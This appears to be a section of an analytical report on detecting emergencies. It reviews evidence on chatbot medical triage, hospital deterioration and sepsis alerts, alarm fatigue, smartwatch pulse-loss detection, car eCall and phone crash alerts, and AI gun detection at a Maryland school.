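The drop from the first row to the second resembles what happens in emergency dispatch when a caller leaves out the decisive fact. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but never did in the other nine.

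These participants had the whole case in writing, so they could not misperceive or miss a symptom, as a frightened relative can. They still didn't know what was worth mentioning. Real patients must also notice that something is wrong, so they may leave out more, but they can answer questions about their own bodies that no written scenario covers.

The second drop was larger than the first. Even when the right condition came up in the conversation, participants often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and left participants to choose between them. Participants did little better than chance. Dispatchers avoid this problem by giving the caller one instruction at a time.

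Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

On their own, the chatbots chose the right level of care in only 56% of cases. Participants using them did so in at most 44%, about the same as the control group, and both groups of participants tended to underestimate the urgency. Recognising a condition is evidently easier than judging how soon it needs treatment. ChatGPT Health also underestimated urgency when it correctly identified ketoacidosis but advised the patient to wait.

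In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this experiment and the Mount Sinai test, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage. The experiment only partly supports that advice. People who searched the web were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition, but no better at deciding what care to seek. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a search engine would probably judge the urgency about as badly.

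OpenAI replied that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The models are from 2024, and current ones would almost certainly do better on their own. It is less clear whether their users would also do better, because the participants' difficulties didn't come from gaps in the models' medical knowledge. Testing with simulated patients played by an AI model doesn't answer this question, because the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

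### Asking before advising

Dispatchers don't expect callers to know which facts matter, so they ask for them. Chatbots do this inconsistently. In the replication of the Mount Sinai test, chatbots asked at least one direct question in 37% of their free-text answers to the patient-style messages. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the test ended after the first answer, it couldn't show whether the questions were the right ones or whether the replies would have changed the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its recommendation. They call this experiment the most important one missing from the field.

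Each question takes time and some patients will stop replying, so asking more is not always better. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, November 2026) looked at when a symptom checker could stop asking questions. The study tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. Given the patient's age and sex, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model scored 0.87 for recognising emergencies. If we picked one emergency and one other case at random, that model would give the emergency the higher probability of being an emergency 87% of the time.

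With an error margin of 5%, the model could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users and would need to ask the others more questions. This applies Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold approach to a symptom checker. A developer could set a tighter margin where a missed emergency would be fatal within the hour, but the model would then have to question more people. Bontrup doesn't recommend replacing existing triage software with these models. On 10,000 real cases, the best of them agreed with an established algorithm only 56% of the time.

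### Results for newer models

OpenAI says its models have improved since the Mount Sinai test. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (18 June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. Doctors reviewed 3,500 responses and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals than either older models or doctors who had unlimited time to write their own answers. The comparison used representative health conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say how many were emergencies. If few were, a model could do very well overall and still handle emergencies badly.

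*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, an independent test from November 2026, examines serious cases more closely. It covers questions about breathing and lung problems, the area in which ChatGPT Health did worst in January.

| Model | Under-triaged, all 150 responses | Under-triaged, 50 high-risk responses | Recognised all warning signs, high-risk |
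|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 68% |

All three models under-triaged high-risk cases more often than average. The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is four responses out of 50, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The 8% is much lower than the 52% from January, but the cases and scoring were different, so only repeating the same test could show how much the product has improved. The Mount Sinai team plans to evaluate updated versions, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (Mount Sinai, 2026).

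OpenAI has since released its GPT-5.6 models. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026), it reported that all of them outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks. Doctors' criteria for the test cover accuracy, communication and completeness as well as whether the model sends people to care when it should, so a higher total score doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed emergencies.

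According to the same announcement, people with access to the original ChatGPT Health had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Testing only the health product would miss those conversations. Someone who mentions a tight chest while asking for a recipe may never open the health section, so the chatbot also has to recognise emergencies in ordinary conversations.

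## What have hospitals learned from too many alerts?

Most alerts from hospital warning systems are false, and even accurate alerts have often failed to help patients. The clearest success is CONCERN, a system that reduced deaths in a large randomised trial. Researchers have several explanations for why only some alerts change care, but they have rarely tested these separately.

### From vital signs to a bedside visit

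A hospital warning system checks every patient on a ward using information that staff already record, whereas a chatbot can only assess someone who writes to it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean example called DeepCARS. A nurse enters the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. The software combines these with earlier readings into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the rapid response team, staff who assess deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. The team reviews the patient and may recommend tests, oxygen or a move to intensive care.

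In a trial of DeepCARS, each of the four hospitals set its alert threshold so that the new model would produce about as many alerts as the existing system. The software also suppressed repeat alerts for the same patient on the same day. If the new model is more accurate, the rapid response team should find more deteriorating patients without making more visits. Two other hospitals could not take part because they had shut down their rapid response systems for financial reasons.

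Older warning systems add up points for abnormal vital signs. Kim and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that concluded these scores, combined with rapid response teams, may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths on adult wards. They mainly blame the scores' poor accuracy, but some accurate alerts have failed too.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue makes staff respond late or not at all. It is best known from intensive care, where ventilators, heart monitors and drug pumps all have their own alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper about an alarm fatigue questionnaire, cites 100 to 400 per bed.

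Estimates of the share of alarms that need action vary less. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* puts it below 23%, and *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* puts it at 10–20%. All four papers are recent, but they take these figures from earlier research. If even 15% of 820 daily alarms needed action, staff would have to respond to 123 a day, so a unit can't just switch the alarms off.

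The narrative review argues that the greatest danger is that after thousands of harmless alarms, staff assume without thinking that the next is harmless too, not that they deliberately dismiss it. A false alarm can therefore reduce the value of later, real alarms. The simple threshold rule ignores this effect because it treats each decision separately.

In a hypothetical example, a ward's warning system detects 80% of deteriorating patients, but it raises so many false alerts that nurses act on only half of the real ones. As a result, 40% of deteriorating patients get help. With a higher alert threshold, the system detects only 60% of them, but if nurses act on 90% of the real alerts, 54% get help.

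### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records. Epic had reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76–83% of the time. In 2021, researchers who tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital found a figure of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

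The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%, according to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government research institute. It still raised alerts in 18% of all 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients, so staff learned little from an alert. They would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

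Part of the gap between the two evaluations comes from how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after treatment had begun. The Copenhagen dispatch software had a similar advantage, because it could detect an arrest from the dispatcher's CPR instructions.

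Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own records. For each system, they used the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

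| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. At the same sensitivity, only 7–14% of the old version's alerts were correct. But the required threshold varied so much between hospitals that one couldn't safely copy another's. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but it also had a larger share of false alerts than Oregon or Emory because fewer of its patients had sepsis.

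The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

The table counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, one in every 21 to 35 alerts was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who spent five minutes on each alert would need about two to three hours to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the same problem at another hospital, where the positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per score. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces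 interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not test whether either version saves lives.

### CONCERN and nurses' worries

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse from small changes, such as paler skin or slight confusion. They then check the patient more often and write comments in the record, but other staff rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The CONCERN system searches the records for these extra checks and comments. For example, if a nurse who would normally check a patient every four hours starts checking every hour, the patient's risk score may rise. The system updates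 the scores hourly and shows them to the care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

Researchers tested CONCERN for a year on 60,893 hospital stays in two US health systems, choosing at random which of 74 hospital units would use it. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of death was 35.6% lower, which is less than the 42% the raw percentages imply.

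The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce, but patients in the CONCERN units had a 24.9% higher risk of such a transfer. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* presents this increase as a sign that staff acted sooner. That is plausible, since deaths fell, but the explanation was made after the results were known.

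CU Anschutz also quotes a researcher as saying that 12% more people left hospital alive. This probably means that patients went home sooner. The number of survivors can't have risen by 12%, because more than 99% of patients survived in both groups.

Kim and colleagues point out that the trial took place largely in the environment where CONCERN was developed, and that such models often do worse elsewhere. CONCERN may be especially sensitive to local habits, because the pattern it relies on could disappear in a hospital where nurses are too busy to record extra checks or have to record hourly checks for everyone.

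### Accurate alerts that did not help

In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of the patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. The alerts were therefore good at identifying patients in danger. But telling a nurse about the alert did not change how many patients died or went to intensive care.

The nurse may have been the wrong person to alert. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) reports a trial of 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis in which the alerts went to the rapid response team instead. Hospital stays were slightly shorter with the alerts, but there were no fewer deaths or transfers to intensive care.

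*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed how each patient's risk was changing. The trial covered 10,422 stays on an 85-bed heart ward. Staff received training, but nobody had to respond to the scores. Patients did no better in beds with the display than in beds without it.

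This was a weaker test than its size suggests. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and the researchers had to exclude these patients' data from the time of the move. Staff tended to move sicker patients to beds with the display, presumably because they found it useful, so the trial lost information about some of the people the display might have helped most. Keim-Malpass and colleagues also counted emergency transfers to intensive care as a bad outcome. If the display prompted earlier transfers, as the CONCERN researchers think theirs did, this measure could have hidden some of the benefit.

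### Promising results without randomisation

The Epic Deterioration Index, a general warning score, sends alerts straight to rapid response teams at 11 New Jersey hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after its introduction. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

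The extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%, which is roughly three fewer deaths per 100 patients. The teams saw about 12 more patients per 100, so they would have had to save more than one in four of these extra patients to account for the whole drop. Some of the benefit may have come from reaching other patients earlier. The researchers credit the whole package, which included staff education and alerts in the patient's record.

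Unexpected deaths on a Toronto hospital's general medicine ward fell by 26% after it introduced CHARTWatch, which alerts doctors and nurses, according to the University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. As in New Jersey, other changes over the same period could have contributed.

An earlier Korean study of DeepCARS, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has a more serious flaw. It compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not, the usual-care group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But if a patient had an arrest an hour after the alert, staff might not have had time to reassess them, and the arrest would then be counted in the usual-care group. This could make the software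 look effective even if the alerts had no effect.

The randomised trial of DeepCARS avoids this problem because its four hospitals switched to the software in a random order. Results are due in 2027. The researchers, who include staff of the company that makes DeepCARS, assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care. If the true rate is closer to the 2% in the earlier study, the trial may have too few arrests to detect a benefit.

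### AI triage in emergency departments

In emergency departments, a nurse usually sorts arriving patients by urgency using a fixed set of rules. AI could help with this, but few researchers have studied its effect on patients. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of research from 2020 to 2025, found only six studies, which tested tools as different as voice-based note-taking and urgency prediction.

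*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial in Istanbul that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported triage system or one of two conventional ones. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used set of rules.

Such a large effect would be surprising, because triage mostly changes how long people wait. The death rate also looks oddly high. The statistical range around the result (0.32 to 0.47) is so narrow that roughly 6% of the Manchester group must have died in the department, unless the analysis was more complicated than a simple comparison. In most emergency departments, well under 1% of patients die. Other hospitals should wait for a second trial before relying on this one.

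### Why some alerts change care

One explanation is that an alert helps when it contains something the staff don't already know. CONCERN fits this explanation because it shows the whole team a worry that might otherwise stay in one nurse's notes. So does *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial with 15,965 patients in which software warned doctors when heart tracings indicated a high risk of death. The alerts reduced deaths, which was the trial's main goal. But neither trial compared its alert with one based on familiar information, so the importance of new information is an inference.

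The idea that timing matters is also an inference, because none of these trials varied when the alert appeared. An early alert can help only if someone would otherwise have acted late. The new Epic model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, which leaves time to act. In Copenhagen, dispatchers largely ignored the alerts but recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later anyway.

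The trials from 2013 and 2014 came closer to testing whether it matters who receives the alert. The first sent alerts to a nurse and the second to a rapid response team, and neither reduced deaths. Naming a responder doesn't seem to be enough by itself to reduce deaths, although the second trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The person responding to an alert may also need a specific job. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which a warning in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In a Thai trial in the same review, an alert shortened the median time only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because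 treatment was already fast.

The pharmacist study tested the warning, the recipient and the clear task together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. CONCERN reduced deaths with a score that staff used in making their own decisions, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting the clear task. To find out whether a defined action helps, a hospital could send the same alert to the same team and choose at random whether it includes an instruction, such as "see this patient within 15 minutes".

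## Can devices in homes and public places detect an emergency without a caller?

Devices can detect some emergencies that nobody has reported, but they monitor people for so long that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Google's smartwatch calls for help when the wearer's pulse stops. It runs several checks first, which prevent most false alarms but make it miss about a third of simulated cardiac arrests. Most emergency calls from cars are false, largely because people press the button by accident. In a Maryland school, an AI alert about a gun led police to handcuff a student who was holding a bag of chips, although staff had already cancelled the alert.

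### Why the base rate falls when nobody calls

People who call an emergency number have already decided that something is wrong, which filters out almost all ordinary situations. That is why as many as one in 152 emergency calls in the Copenhagen trial concerned a cardiac arrest. A device that monitors people continuously has no such filter. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites an incidence of 50 to 100 arrests per 100,000 people per year. At that rate, a device monitoring one person would encounter an arrest once every 1,000 to 2,000 years on average.

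Specificity is also harder to interpret when there are no calls to count, because it depends on how researchers divide up the time. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues, 2026) converts published figures for three wrist-worn systems into false alarms per user-year, the number a person would get by wearing the device for a year. The table adds a smart speaker that listens for eight hours a night.

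| System | Published specificity | Counted per | False alarms per user-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker, single sounds | 99.8% | 2.5 seconds | about 9,200 |
| DETECT wristband | 99.9% | minute | 526 |
| HEART-SAFE method | 94.1% | hour | 511 |
| Google smartwatch, before it asks the wearer | 99.6% | day | 1.4 |

The DETECT wristband and the HEART-SAFE method produce almost the same number of false alarms, even though the wristband seems far more specific. Google's system has a slightly lower specificity than the wristband (99.6% versus 99.9%) but produces about 370 times fewer false alarms.

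### Listening for agonal breathing

A smart speaker by the bed could in principle detect agonal breathing when the patient is alone. In *Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, Chan, Rea and colleagues (2019) trained software to recognise it using 236 clips from emergency calls in and around Seattle. They played the clips through a loudspeaker at different distances, with and without background noise, to produce 7,316 recordings. As negative examples, they used household noise and recordings from a sleep laboratory, including snoring and sleep apnoea.

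The software estimates the probability of agonal breathing in each 2.5-second piece of sound. It recognised 97% of the gasps. The researchers then tested it on 164 hours of sleep sounds that 35 people had recorded at home. It mistook 0.22% of the 236,666 pieces for agonal breathing, which came to 515 false detections, or about three an hour.

Chan and colleagues reduced the errors by using the rhythm of agonal breathing, typically three to six gasps a minute. When the software counted a detection only if another followed within 10 to 20 seconds, the false positive rate fell to 0.00127%. That is about three false detections in the 164 hours, or one a week for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. When the software also required a third gasp, there were no false detections.

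Waiting for a third gasp would add only 10 to 20 seconds and probably wouldn't reduce sensitivity much. If the software had a 97% chance of recognising each gasp independently, it would recognise three in a row 91% of the time. Agonal breathing lasts about four minutes, so there would usually be further chances to detect it.

However, 164 hours is only about 20 nights. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be one every 55 hours, or about one a week. The software had also trained on five minutes of sound from each of the 35 sleepers, so it might do worse in a new bedroom.

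Nobody has shown that the system would detect a real cardiac arrest in a bedroom either. Many of the original clips came from callers who had put the phone next to the patient's mouth, and the researchers tested detection by playing clips through a loudspeaker. The system would miss patients who don't gasp, perhaps half of the total. The researchers didn't connect it to an emergency service, and proposed that a real product sound an alarm the user could cancel.

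### Smartwatches that detect a lost pulse

Every cardiac arrest stops the pulse, whether or not the patient gasps. Google's Pixel Watch 3 has a feature called Loss of Pulse Detection, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in 2025. The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat, and an accelerometer measures movement (Shah and Sunshine, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*).

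The watch starts checking for a lost pulse when the pulse signal drops suddenly and the wrist goes still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. If the probability is high enough, the watch switches on additional lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse. If it finds none, it vibrates and displays a message, then repeats the prompt with a sound. The wearer can end the process by tapping the screen or deliberately moving the arm. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call emergency services and gives the wearer's location and the reason for the call.

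The order of the checks also saves power. The first check uses sensors that are usually on already, and the watch turns on the other sensors only when it detects a possible problem.

#### How Google simulated an arrest

Cardiac arrests are so rare that the researchers couldn't wait for volunteers to have one. They began with patients who wore a watch while doctors tested their implanted defibrillators, a procedure that involves briefly stopping the heart. The pulse signal at the wrist looked much the same as when a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to a healthy person's arm, so the researchers used tourniquets for most of the work.

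In a study of 135 people, the watch detected 69.3% of cardiac arrests simulated with a tourniquet, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance document (FDA, 2025). This fell to 64.5% after an adjustment for the watch's performance when people also simulated a collapse. A tourniquet reproduces the missing pulse but not other features of a cardiac arrest, such as a gradual fall in blood pressure or the jerking movements some patients make. Jerking could delay or prevent detection because the watch only analyses data when the wearer is still.

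#### How many calls it makes

Before the launch, Google found one mistaken emergency call in more than 21 years of combined wear. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one call in four years of wear to one in 800. The FDA document gives a later figure from real use of one call per 75 person-years, but it doesn't include the number of calls behind that figure or indicate whether any was for a real arrest. Wearers cleared more than 98% of the watch's prompts before it called anyone. Jake Sunshine, one of the researchers, said in 2026 that there were fewer false positives after the launch than before it and that emergency services hadn't complained. UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), which reports his remarks, gives no numbers.

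If one cardiac arrest occurs per 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, the watch would make 13 to 27 calls for each arrest that occurs. It would detect about two-thirds of arrests, so it would make 20 to 40 calls for each one it detects. About half of arrests have a witness who could call anyway, so it would make roughly 40 to 80 calls for each arrest it detects that would otherwise go unnoticed. The calls may still be worthwhile if acting on a real arrest does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

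The benefit is probably smaller than Google suggests. Shah and Sunshine note that in the Seattle area, 20% of patients survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one. They infer that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones could save one life. But a human witness can start chest compressions immediately, while a watch can only call for help. If the wearer is alone, the dispatcher has nobody to coach through telephone CPR, and the crew may have to get through a locked door.

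#### Who can use it

The FDA cleared the feature in February 2025 for sale without a prescription, after finding it substantially equivalent to an earlier Fitbit feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. Clearance on this basis doesn't require evidence that the feature saves lives. The feature was already available in 14 countries, according to Shi (2025), a Google product manager. The European Resuscitation Council is more cautious and, in its 2025 guidelines, recommends wearable arrest detection only within formal research programmes, as Edgar and colleagues note.

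The feature is off by default. It is not intended for people under 22 or for those whose doctors have identified a high risk of sudden cardiac death, for example because of coronary artery disease. Arrests should therefore be less common among its intended users than in the general population, so the feature would make more calls for each arrest it detects.

### Wristbands tested on real arrests

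Edgar and colleagues tested another device, the DETECT wristband, on intensive care patients in the Netherlands who were being taken off life support because they had no realistic chance of recovery. They refined the software on two groups of patients, then tested it on 23 more. It detected all 23 cardiac arrests, with one false alert in 172.5 hours.

These were the first tests of such software on a series of cardiac arrests that were neither simulated nor induced. None of the patients had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator could correct, as in 60–80% of arrests outside hospital. Their blood pressure usually fell gradually, whereas Google's watch is designed to detect a sudden loss of pulse. The watch may therefore miss some arrests of this kind, but its published tests can't show how many.

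The wristband's 100% doesn't make it a better product than Google's watch. One false alert in 172.5 hours is about 51 a year, even though these patients were sedated and motionless. Cooking or cycling would disturb the signal much more. The researchers also ran the software on recordings afterwards, so it never had to call for help. The same is true of *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable*, a case report about a patient who had an arrest while cycling alone. The wristband data showed the pulse disappearing 8 to 10 seconds before the fall.

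Google's developers gave up sensitivity to protect emergency services from false calls. Hup and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold instead and letting the wearer cancel the extra alarms. They had volunteers wear watches that gave alarms at random times by sound, vibration or both. When the watch vibrated, with or without sound, the volunteers cancelled 98.3% of the alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. A 20-second wait would cut the roughly 500 yearly false alarms from the DETECT and HEART-SAFE systems to about two.

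Two false calls per user-year would still mean 2,000 to 4,000 false calls for each arrest. The wearer would also have to cancel an alarm more than once a day, and might soon turn the feature off. Cancelling is probably harder than the experiment suggests, because its 25 participants were awake, knew that alarms were coming and could win a bonus for being fast.

### Cars that call for help

The largest body of field data comes from eCall, a system that Europe has required in new car models since 2018. It phones an emergency centre automatically after a serious crash, and people in the car can also call by pressing a button. *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,886 incidents with an eCall between April 2021 and September 2025. Of these, 80.6% were false, with a rate of 55.3% for automatic calls and 94.0% for button calls.

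Other countries report similar problems. EENA, an association that works on Europe's 112 emergency number, reports in *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) that only 53,682 of 356,746 eCalls in 15 European countries in 2024 were for real emergencies. In the UK that year, about a third of automatic calls and three-quarters of button calls were false, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025).

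The Finnish figure for false calls may be too low. Mesimäki and colleagues counted a call as valid if it led to an official task, even if the crew drove out and found nothing. The rescue workers they interviewed said that almost all the eCall alarms they had encountered were false.

Most false calls take little time. They lasted an average of 40 seconds in Finland, which adds up to about 40 hours a year for the whole country. But when nobody in the car answers, the emergency centre may have to send someone to look. One crew searched a busy city street for a car that turned out to be driving normally. An interviewee also described long emergency drives to false alarms, which put the crew and other drivers at risk.

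The benefit has also been small so far. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency that commissioned the research, calculates that automatic calls prevented about one death between 2019 and 2023, an estimate not based on any particular crash in which the researchers could show that eCall saved someone. Other people usually report a serious crash quickly, and only about one Finnish car in eight has the system. It should help most when a car leaves an empty road. The RAC Foundation cites a 2023 crash in Cardiff that killed three people and seriously injured two, where nobody found the car for 46 hours.

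#### Filtering out the false calls

Some carmakers route eCalls through their own service centres, where staff speak to the driver before contacting emergency services. In Finland, only 1.9% of the calls these centres passed on were false, compared with 87.6% of those that came directly from cars. The 1.9% doesn't show how many real emergencies the centres delayed or failed to pass on.

EENA warns against responding only to crashes that someone has confirmed. A silent line can mean the driver pressed the button by mistake, or that the driver is unconscious, which is when an automatic call is most useful. A service centre can safely dismiss a call when the driver says everything is fine, but not when nobody responds.

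Better design could prevent many of the false calls. The Finnish researchers found 88 car models that produced unusually many eCalls, most of them false. One model, with a fleet of 3,941 cars, produced 1,336 calls, 94% of them false. The data didn't identify individual vehicles, so a few faulty cars may have made many of these calls. Mesimäki and colleagues suggest that false button calls may come from a badly placed button, and false automatic calls from a technical fault or an oversensitive sensor.

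### Phones and watches that detect crashes and falls

Apple introduced car crash detection with the iPhone 14 in 2022. That winter, dispatch centres near American ski resorts began receiving calls from the phones of people who had fallen over in the snow. KUNC (2023) reported that Pitkin County, Colorado, received 15 to 20 a day. MacRumors (2022) reported that Summit County, also in Colorado, received 71 in one weekend, none of them for an emergency.

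A hard fall on skis can produce a jolt like that of a car crash, and thousands of people fall at a resort on a busy day. A phone's crash-detection threshold that works on the road can therefore cause false alarms on a ski slope. The phone's location would be useful evidence, since a car crash is unlikely there. But a skier who hits a tree may need help, so switching crash detection off at resorts would risk missing real emergencies.

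Apple released an update in November 2022 that it said would optimise crash detection. Summit County still received 338 automatic notifications in December and 524 in January, up from 111 in November, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The update clearly didn't solve the problem, though it may have had some effect, since the rise could partly reflect more people skiing in midwinter. The county's two call-takers followed up every notification, and if they couldn't reach the phone's owner, the ski patrol went to look.

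Crash detection can also save people. Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out* describes a British rescue and a false alarm that led Derbyshire Police to search for a woman, whom they found safe in a field. Such stories show that both outcomes happen, but not how many false calls there are for each rescue.

A fall detector's alarms are more likely to be real when its users fall often. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a test with 23 people at high risk of falling, who carried phones for 2,070 days in total. The system detected 27 of their 37 falls and raised one false alarm per 46 days of use. Its specificity was above 99.9%, but only 37.5% of its alarms were for real falls.

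These participants fell about once every eight weeks. For someone who falls once a year, the same system would raise about eight false alarms a year and have a 73% chance of detecting the fall, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. Nearly half of the false alarms in the test were stumbles, which don't need an ambulance but which a doctor might want to know about.

### Cameras at pools and schools

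Some pools use cameras to detect swimmers who have stopped moving underwater and to alert a lifeguard. The lifeguard can check by looking, so a false alert takes only a few seconds to rule out and the threshold for alerts can be low. But too many false alerts would cause alarm fatigue. In a hypothetical pool with 20 false alerts a day and one drowning in ten years, lifeguards would get 73,000 false alerts for each real one. A system that alerts only when a swimmer stops moving would also miss the earlier struggle at the surface that Frank Pia filmed.

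Gun-detection cameras can lead to a much more dangerous response. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's AI system, made by Omnilert, flagged a possible gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, ordered Allen to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him.

#### Where the human check failed

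The school district has people review the system's alerts. Particle News, citing district records, gives the following times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The AI system flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert |
| About 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The reviewers correctly canceled the warning within about two minutes. But the principal didn't know this and told the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called for help. For at least 11 minutes, the principal had a gun warning that other staff knew was false.

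The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the system had worked as designed because it requires human verification. The reviewers' check did work as designed, but it could protect Allen only if it stopped the alert from reaching the police. The principal was able to pass on the original warning without confirming that it was still active, and nothing seems to have prompted the police to check with the reviewers before confronting Allen.

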